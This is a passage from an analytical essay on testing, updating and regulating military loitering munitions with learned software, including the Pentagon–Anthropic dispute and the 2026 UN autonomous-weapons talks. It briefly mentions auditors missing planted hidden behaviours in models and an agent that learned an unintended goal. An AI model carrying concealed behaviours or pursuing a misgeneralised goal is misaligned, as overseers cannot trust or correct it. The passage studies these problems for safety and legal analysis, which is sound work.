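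Rollback fails in several situations that are quite likely in a war. If a frozen munition misbehaves because the coast has filled with a new type of radar, there is no earlier software to go back to. If the ground station's faulty rule for counting successes lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60, restoring 0.80 helps only until the same rule lowers it again. Rollback can also bring back the problem an update was meant to fix. If engineers retrained the network because the enemy had begun using decoys, the old network will leave fishing boats alone but attack the decoys.

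Ariane 5 is the classic example of the danger of trusting old software in new conditions. Its builders reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket followed a different flight path and gained horizontal speed faster, so a number became too large for the space the program allowed for it. The rocket broke up less than a minute into its first flight in June 1996.

If engineers roll back to the old network and it also attacks the boat when they replay the recording, the retraining was not the whole cause, and they should look at the receiver, the memory or the surroundings.

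### How many clean trials it takes

Whether engineers repair the network or replace it, someone has to decide that the munition can fly again. Suppose its true rate of wrong attacks is p per trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

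Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

How safe an error rate of one in 10,000 is depends on what counts as a trial. If a munition passes 50 fishing boats per mission and wrongly attacks one boat in 10,000, munitions of this type will hit a fishing boat about once every 200 missions.

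At 20 live trials a day, 30,000 trials take more than four years. A programme that updates its munitions every month would have time for only 600, enough to show that the rate is below 0.5% but no lower. Simulated trials are far cheaper, but they test the munition against a simulated coast, which may differ from a real one. The trials must also be independent and typical of real use. A thousand passes over the same three boats are closer to three trials than to a thousand, and trials in calm weather reveal little about how the munition behaves in storms.

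### How much evidence survives an update

Adding up clean trials from several versions would be a mistake, because it assumes that the versions fail equally often, which is the very thing in doubt. But an update need not wipe out all the earlier evidence. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two decide differently:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of situations in which the two versions decide differently

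Engineers can estimate how often the two versions decide differently by replaying old recordings through both, without new flights. Suppose the old version has passed 30,000 trials, and the two versions make the same decision on 30,000 independent recordings. By the rule of three, the old version probably fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations, and the two versions probably differ in fewer than 1 in 10,000. The new version's failure rate is therefore probably below 2 in 10,000.

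An update that changes something important will not agree that well with the old version. Suppose the two versions differ on 2% of recordings. The engineers can then concentrate their trials on situations of that kind. If the new version passes 600 independent trials there, it fails in at most 0.5% of those situations, and 0.5% of 2% is again 1 in 10,000. Testing from scratch would have taken 30,000 trials.

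A diagnosis also helps here, though it is not strictly necessary for returning the munition to service. Engineers who know that steady pulse rates caused the trouble know which situations to test, but they still have to search for other kinds of failure, as the repaired Go programs showed.

The shortcut has limits, because the recordings come from flights that the old version steered, and the new one may fly somewhere else. The recordings also contain no examples of what the enemy will do later. The bound loosens with every update. If each update adds 1 in 10,000, a bound that starts at 1 in 10,000 reaches 11 in 10,000 after ten updates, so a programme has to repeat the full trials from time to time.

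Nobody can make this comparison between one version and the next if the munition learns in operation. If it adjusts only its attack threshold, though, one set of trials can cover many settings. A boat that scores high enough for attack at a threshold of 0.80 also scores high enough at 0.75, so trials at 0.75 cover wrong attacks at every higher threshold. If the run-time monitor blocks attacks below 0.75, as suggested earlier, the trial evidence still holds however the munition adjusts its threshold. This method doesn't work for a munition that adjusts a million weights, because there is no single worst case for engineers to test.

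### What aviation regulators do about learning

Civil aviation regulators typically want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. So regulators judge software largely by how its developers built it. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that check it. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "ignore fishing radars" to particular values among a trained model's weights in this way.

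The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning emphasises the training data and process. It covers models that are frozen at approval and excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay as they were at approval, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and calls for treating the two differently. Neither document offers an established route for approving an aircraft whose safety depends on neural network weights that change in flight. NASA's F-15 flew with such networks, but only as a research aircraft.

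An armed force may reasonably accept more risk than an airline, especially if an outdated weapon would lead to its own soldiers' deaths. That is a reason for a looser bound on the munition's failure rate, but the rate is no easier to determine.

### Who is left to do the testing

The United States has lost some of its capacity to check such weapons independently. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office in May 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, reports in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office then planned to cover 152 programmes, down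 from 251 the year before.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The armed services run many tests themselves, so the weapons are still tested, but fewer independent people check whether the tests were good enough. Oversight of quickly changing weapons may suffer most. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that in fiscal 2024 the office had received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes.

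DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office continued to ensure adequate testing, but acknowledges gaps in the ability to test long-range, networked attacks on open-air ranges. Such tests might reveal a fault like the one between two updated components. Outsiders now have less information, because by August 2026 the office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

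A shortage of staff who understand AI is another bottleneck. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. More staff would not solve everything, because the methods and tools for this work are still emerging, as the Pentagon's developmental testers state in USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

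### When the model belongs to a supplier

All these steps assume that the investigators have access to the network. If a company owns it, they may need the company's help to examine it and especially to retrain it. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how difficult that dependence can become, though it is only an analogy for weapon controllers because Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

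In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter its model, Claude, during military operations, and that the model might "drift", or get worse, as the company introduced new data.

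The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation in August. It found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. It cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

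On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On the point about access, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that it read the word "manipulate" in the law as requiring no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

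The ruling is not final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

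The two courts' technical descriptions can both be right, because they describe different moments. The supplier has no influence over a model after delivering it, but has a great deal over the next version until that is delivered. A repair also needs that influence. If a weapon ran on such a model and began attacking fishing boats, the armed force would have to give the supplier recordings of the failures, because the supplier could not observe the failures itself. The supplier would then train a new version, and testing would begin again.

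A supplier that can remove a fault from a model through training can also add a restriction that way. The California court noted that the record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would fail to catch drift or hidden biases. One possible explanation is that such problems are hard to find, since investigators in the auditing experiments often missed planted behaviours even when looking for them. But this is a problem with any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

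Removing a supplier also creates a safety problem. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If a weapon depended on a model, replacing that model would be an update that changed nearly everything, and very little of the old test record would still apply.

Some arrangements between full dependence on the supplier and excluding it look better than either. The armed force could hold a copy of the weights and the data used for each update, keep every earlier version, and have the right to hire another company to retrain the model. The supplier would deliver new versions as files, with no remote access, and the armed force would decide when to install them. This is realistic for a small radar classifier but harder for a large pretrained model, because its weights are worth billions to the supplier and few other companies could retrain it.

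In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring rights in military AI systems, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the dispute with Anthropic soon showed its strategy to be conflicted. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the appeals ruling creates uncertainty for companies that want to work with the military. If CCIA is right, some of the suppliers best able to repair a model may decline military work.

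A programme office should settle its access to the model's weights before it buys the weapon. A briefing note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the United Nations disarmament office UNODA published for the 2026 talks, describes procurement as the phase in which armed forces carry out legal reviews and assurance, and specify how people and machines will interact. An office that first asks for the weights after a munition has hit a boat has little bargaining power, and its remaining munitions stay grounded while lawyers negotiate.

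## How much control and understanding the rules should require

An armed force is more likely to pay for abort links, recorders and access to a supplier's weights if a rule requires it to. The existing rules come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its principle of distinction permits attacks only on military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. These rules predate learned software, and governments disagree about what they require of someone whose weapon may no longer behave as it did in testing.

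The GGE argued about this in its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of one of the main debates. Speech-recognition software produced it, in places from an interpreter's English, so it is more reliable on what each delegation wanted than on the exact words.

### Intervening during an operation

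Ireland proposed that people must be able to judge whether an attack is lawful and to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". It specified that this did not mean constant direct control. Norway and Pakistan supported the idea because they disliked the chair's draft, which let people control a weapon indirectly if they determined that its use would comply with IHL. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that a state could satisfy the whole draft paragraph by making that determination in good faith before launch, even if it had no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander can take great care in launching a munition even if nobody can recall it.

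Norway added that the duty of constant care may require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, already obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under that duty alone, an operator has less to answer for if the weapon provides less information. If the loitering munition transmits nothing, for example, its turn towards a fishing boat never becomes apparent to anyone. Requiring people to retain some ability to intervene would at least partly solve this problem.

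Singapore called the Irish wording impossible to put into practice. An air-defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, and Singapore's delegate doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully in that time. Finland objected that every weapon has a point of no return and suggested deleting the words "throughout the operation of the system". Israel wanted the text to recognise that people also exercise judgement beforehand, when they design the weapon, set its limits and plan the mission.

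Singapore and Finland are right about the last seconds of an attack. But in the earlier time budget, the operator of the searching munition had ample time, and neither country explained in its objection why that operator should be unable to intervene. Norway's delegate replied to Singapore that the wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law required them to make one. A rule could therefore require a working means of intervention up to the point of no return, and require designers to justify how early that point comes.

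Finland also argued that a weapon's own software can abort an attack when its operator no longer can. This is true and useful when the abort depends on speed or position, which a run-time monitor can check. It is little help if the software that must abort the attack has itself started to misclassify fishing boats as air-defence sites.

The United States proposed that people should be able to intervene "to the extent feasible". Feasibility is a familiar standard in this area of law and means roughly what is practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. But designers partly decide what will be feasible. For example, nobody could have recalled the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because it carried no antenna. The qualification would be reasonable if it applied when a state chose the design, but it would make the requirement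 much weaker if it applied only on the day of the attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the adopted report no longer refers to design and development, which makes it harder to argue that the requirement applies when the design is chosen. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

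### Control over effects

The ICRC took a position between these. Its delegate told the September session that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations also included human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, as one of several restrictions.

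On this view, tight limits can partly make up for a missing radio link. Suppose a commander checks that a strip of sea is empty and then launches a munition that nobody can recall. If boats arrive at random, on average one every two hours, the chance that at least one has arrived after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2):

| Time since the check | Chance that a boat has arrived |
| --- | --- |
| 15 seconds | 0.2% |
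| 5 minutes | 4% |
| 40 minutes | 28% |
| 6 hours | 95% |

An artillery shell that lands within a minute needs no abort command because the gunner's judgement is still current when it hits. After 40 minutes, the commander's judgement is much less reliable, so there is a stronger case for being able to intervene. The rules could base the required ability to intervene on how long the weapon acts and how quickly its surroundings change. This would meet Singapore's objection without exempting weapons that search for hours.

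However, the table covers only changes at sea. If the munition itself has changed, the commander may be wrong about its effects from the start. A limit on time or area still works in that case, as long as it doesn't depend on the learned software, but a limit on target types works much less well. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. This would rule out a civilian bus that soldiers are using, for instance, because the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The restriction would prevent mistakes caused by a change in a target's status, but it would not protect a fishing boat from a munition that had begun to classify the boat's radar as military.

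The delegations also disagreed about whether such limits should be obligatory. The ICRC considered the listed measures a minimum and all of them necessary, though the details would vary. Israel and Canada read them as options to suit the circumstances, and Israel's delegate said that the United States and South Korea agreed. Denmark welcomed the deletion from the draft of a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit restored. Norway's delegate called it a practical way to make someone reauthorise the weapon after a certain number of attacks. For a weapon that learns, this is one of the most useful limits on the list, because each reauthorisation is a chance to compare the weapon's settings with the tested ones.

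The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports that, a week after the report was adopted, the chair told a preparatory meeting that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". Israel preferred the new order because the old phrase could suggest continuous supervision. Pakistan warned that the new order could imply that a machine may control itself, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for "human" to apply to both terms. The United Kingdom replied to similar concerns that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state needs. The British point is good because an automatic boundary is also a control, although a person still has to choose it.

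The United States had objected more fundamentally to the concept of human control. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that in 2025 the American delegation called human control a new term that IHL does not require and that states interpret differently. The delegation wanted negotiators to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures instead. That approach could produce clear rules, but only if the measures are binding, and the United States and others resisted binding measures in September.

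### Weapons that change their own mission parameters

Under the December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS, states were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, even by learning in operation, unless a person intervened. This is the clause that deals most directly with adaptation, yet it is unclear how much adaptation it covers. It did not define mission parameters. If they are the instructions that people give a weapon for a mission, such as its area, duration and type of target, the results would look like this:

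| Change | Does the weapon modify its mission parameters? |
| --- | --- |
| The munition extends its own search area out to sea | Yes |
| Its engagement threshold drifts from 0.80 to 0.60 | Arguably, though each step is tiny |
| It adjusts its weights and begins to recognise fishing radars as air-defence radars | On paper no, because its target type is still "air-defence radar" |
| A stored track makes one boat look suspicious | Probably not |
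| A maintainer installs a retrained network | No, because a person makes the change |

The third row is the most worrying, since the munition would obey its instructions as it understood them and still attack the wrong boats. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, also records worries about the word "significantly" and about continuous AI updates. The chair later tried to reduce the ambiguity by using "material" throughout his revised draft, explaining on 3 September that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully vague, according to another United Nations transcript. "Material" is hardly more precise, and a workable test would be to run the changed weapon and the approved version, rather than the previous day's version, on the same recordings and count how often their decisions differ.

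Israel, China and the United States objected to the clause. By September the draft barred modifications unless a human executed or authorised them, and Israel proposed to bar only modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL". Its delegate argued that lawful updates can take place within legal and technical limits set in advance, without real-time human involvement.

Israel's argument is sound for simple settings. If the munition can move its threshold only within a range that engineers have tested at its lowest value, a person has in effect approved the whole range. But Israel's replacement wording would remove the check that makes this safe. It may be possible to tell whether a change violates IHL only from its results, and a slow change may become apparent only after several wrong attacks. It would be better to keep the requirement for human authorisation and let people authorise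 a tested range beforehand.

Türkiye interpreted the clause similarly. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said shortly before the adoption that the paragraph does not preclude autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised. The statement implies that some version of the clause was still in the text that afternoon. Authorising a range works for one threshold but not for a million weights, because engineers can't find a worst case among them to test.

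China objected that the clause could lead to constant human control and seemed to rule out giving a weapon reliable authority in advance. Türkiye's reading answers the second objection. The first has some force for a weapon that must often change its route or search pattern, but such changes are not necessarily material.

Belgium asked which human approves the change. An operator who taps "accept" on a message during a mission has intervened, but sees almost nothing of the software and has probably learned to trust it. Different people could approve different changes. The operator or commander can sensibly approve a new area or task, since both can see what the change involves. Someone who has test results for the new version should approve changes to how the munition recognises targets, which in practice means waiting until after the mission.

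The draft clause once applied only while the weapon was active in an operational context. Removing those words, which Denmark welcomed, helps because the clause could now also cover a ground station that lowers the threshold between missions, as in the example where every silenced radar counted as a success.

### Being able to switch the weapon off

The December text's separate clause on deactivation joined timely deactivation and a built-in mechanism such as self-destruction with "and/or". A munition with an abort command but no self-destruct timer would therefore comply, as would one with a timer but no antenna to receive an abort command. A timer limits how long a mistake can last, but it cannot save a boat that the munition is already diving at.

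China's delegate proposed different wording, which he read out in English: "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". He noted that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. The phrase "as needed" would have let the state that builds the weapon decide whether to include these capabilities. But China's version would have applied during development, when engineers decide whether to fit an abort receiver.

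A serious military argument against a strong version of this clause is that an enemy who can imitate the abort command can switch off a ship's defences, and that a ship under missile attack may be safer if its guns keep firing. But the clause is about whether people can deactivate the weapon, not whether they must do so at a particular moment. The ICRC made the same distinction about several of the measures, which require that a user be able to do certain things but not always do them. The risk of false commands is a reason to authenticate the link, as armed forces already do for other radio traffic.

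This requires the least knowledge of the weapon's software of all the disputed requirements. Human Rights Watch wanted both clauses kept. Neither is on its list of what the final report dropped, which suggests that some form of each survived.

### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a weapon with learned software, this legal review depends heavily on test results. The ICRC's 2006 guide to such reviews also covers weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. Some major military powers, including the United States and Israel, have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

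Under the December text, states "should" review both new and modified weapons, and Acheson records concern that this made the reviews mere recommendations. Judging by Türkiye's statement, the paragraph on legal reviews contained "must" by the afternoon of 4 September. Türkiye, which is also not a party to the protocol, accepted the word on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, so the change may not require any state to do more than before.

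Lawyers review a weapon on the assumption that people will use the version they examined. Even updating drones every two weeks would require 26 reviews a year for one type, and the goal of the Australian proposal described earlier is to update within 48 hours. Reviewing every update from scratch is unrealistic at that pace. Lawyers could instead approve a kind of change in advance, such as retraining on new camouflage, provided the new version still ignores the civilian vehicles in a fixed set of recordings. They would review any update that failed this test. This approach also fails for munitions that each learn separately, because nobody has tested the resulting versions.

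It is also unclear which components count as part of the weapon. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the phrase "operating together" is so loose that mandatory review could cover sensors and software that are not themselves weapons, merely because they may feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting. He doubts that governments clearly intended this. Reviewing every radar and server in a network would be unmanageable. Yet in the earlier example, the attack on the fishing boat depended on new receiver firmware as well as a retrained neural network, and reviewing the neural network alone would have missed the problem. States could limit mandatory review to components whose changes measurably alter which objects the weapon attacks.

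US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is more specific than anything in the UN text. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended must terminate it or seek further input from them. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. The directive also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

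The directive also requires the Pentagon to test a weapon again if someone changes it after its initial operational testing. Engineers rerun earlier tests, a process called regression testing, to check that the safety features still work. They also look for new operating states and for changes in how the weapon moves between states. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) interprets the rule as covering changes caused by machine learning.

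That interpretation is sensible, but states describe ordinary software better than neural networks. The loitering munition might have three states, searching, tracking and attacking, and start an attack whenever a score reaches 0.80. After its weights change, its states and rule are the same, so comparing states would reveal no difference, even though fishing boats now score 0.90. The regression tests would catch the change only if they included enough fishing boats. The directive would fit learned software better if it also required comparing the old version's decisions with the new version's.

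The directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country. This may help explain why the United States requires an off switch in its own weapons while opposing a broad international duty of human control.

### Whether lawful use requires an explanation

In 2021 the ICRC called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The July 2026 draft did not go that far, but it required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its August paper, the ICRC linked these requirements to the prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, reasoning that people cannot limit effects they cannot anticipate. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not consider these agreed legal terms with a shared meaning, and he added clarifications. According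 to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report contains none of the four. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

In the chair's summary, the remaining requirement is that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This does not include an explanation of why the munition turned towards a particular boat, and the question is whether the law should also require one.

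Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that people overrate explainability. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the demand for explainable AI does not apply to them, and most of the rest use AI simple enough to explain easily. For the few that are truly opaque, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the people who design and troubleshoot them, while users benefit more from good teamwork between human and machine. He also warns that an explainable system may give its users a false sense that it is unlikely to make mistakes.

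An example with two munitions supports him. Nobody can explain the first one's decisions, but it has passed 30,000 independent, realistic trials without a wrong attack. The second provides a clear reason for every decision but has passed only 100 trials. By the rule of three, the first one's rate of wrong attacks could be as high as 1 in 10,000, and the second one's as high as 3 in 100. A commander operating near fishing boats should choose the first, and could more easily defend that choice in law. Singapore's delegate observed that the standard under IHL is what people can expect of a weapon in normal use, not perfect prediction. A low and well-measured error rate fits that standard, whether or not anyone can explain each error.

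The example also shows a limit of Wood's argument. If the first munition learns in operation for three weeks, its 30,000 trials no longer describe how it behaves. Its operators, who already couldn't explain its behaviour, can no longer predict it from those trials. Using it near the boats would be hard to reconcile with a rule against weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate. The operators can solve this without an explanation by restoring the tested version, if it still suits the conditions, or by testing the new one. So an explanation is not strictly necessary for lawful use, but without one the law depends more on tests, which learning in operation makes less reliable.

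Wood's distinction between users and troubleshooters leads to a similar conclusion. Correcting a weapon that has gone wrong is a troubleshooter's job, and Wood accepts that explanations are valuable for troubleshooting. But a strict legal duty to explain could backfire. Some interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks that have learned nothing, and a manufacturer could use equally poor explanations to satisfy a loosely worded duty.

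Losing traceability may matter more than losing explainability. The December text called for states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and investigators can't do that for a munition that recorded neither its weights nor its sensor data. Engineers already know how to keep such records, but they can't yet reliably explain an unexpected change in a large network.

At a symposium described in the *Future of Warfare and Law Series* from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, many scientists and technologists acknowledged that they did not fully understand how future autonomous weapons would reach lethal decisions that comply with the law. They also did not know how precise the weapons would be when armed forces received them. The uncertainty about precision is more serious legally, because precision directly affects civilian harm, but it is also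 easier to remedy, with trials.

### Whether control through software is still human control

In 2018 a contributor to the ICRC's law and policy blog argued that control through software is itself human control, an argument that would make much of this dispute unnecessary. On this view, people write the software and the weapon carries it out, so autonomy changes how and when people exercise control without removing it.

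This is convincing for a rule-based weapon such as Phalanx, because a programmer chose the rules it follows. With learned software, people choose how to train the weapon, but the result may not be what they wanted. In one experiment, researchers had full control over an agent's training and tried to teach it to collect a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead.

The argument holds in a weaker form for a frozen model. People control the weapon to the extent that testing has shown it does what they intended, and they decide whether to use it. The argument is weaker still if the weapon learns in operation, because its designers choose only the learning rule and the examples come from the battlefield. An enemy can deliberately supply some of those examples, which would give the enemy some control over the weapon too.

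The argument works better as a claim about responsibility. Under the December text, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A commander who releases a munition that rewrites its own weights is responsible for that decision, but holding the commander responsible afterwards does not give anyone a way to stop the munition.

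### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE could only make recommendations, so it asked the Seventh Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By then 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were parties to the convention. Those 70 were a majority of about 55%, based on the chair's figure of 128 parties.

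A majority was not enough because, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out, the consensus rule gives every state an effective veto. Austria had argued in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide on its own forms of human control. On 18 November, the ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) was still urging states to act. JURIST reported that the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

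The September text is therefore not itself binding. Existing IHL still applies, but whether anyone has to retest a munition after retraining it depends largely on national rules such as the US directive.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia has said that moving the discussion to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty among willing states could include the stronger clauses on intervention, deactivation and traceability, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of the earlier treaties.
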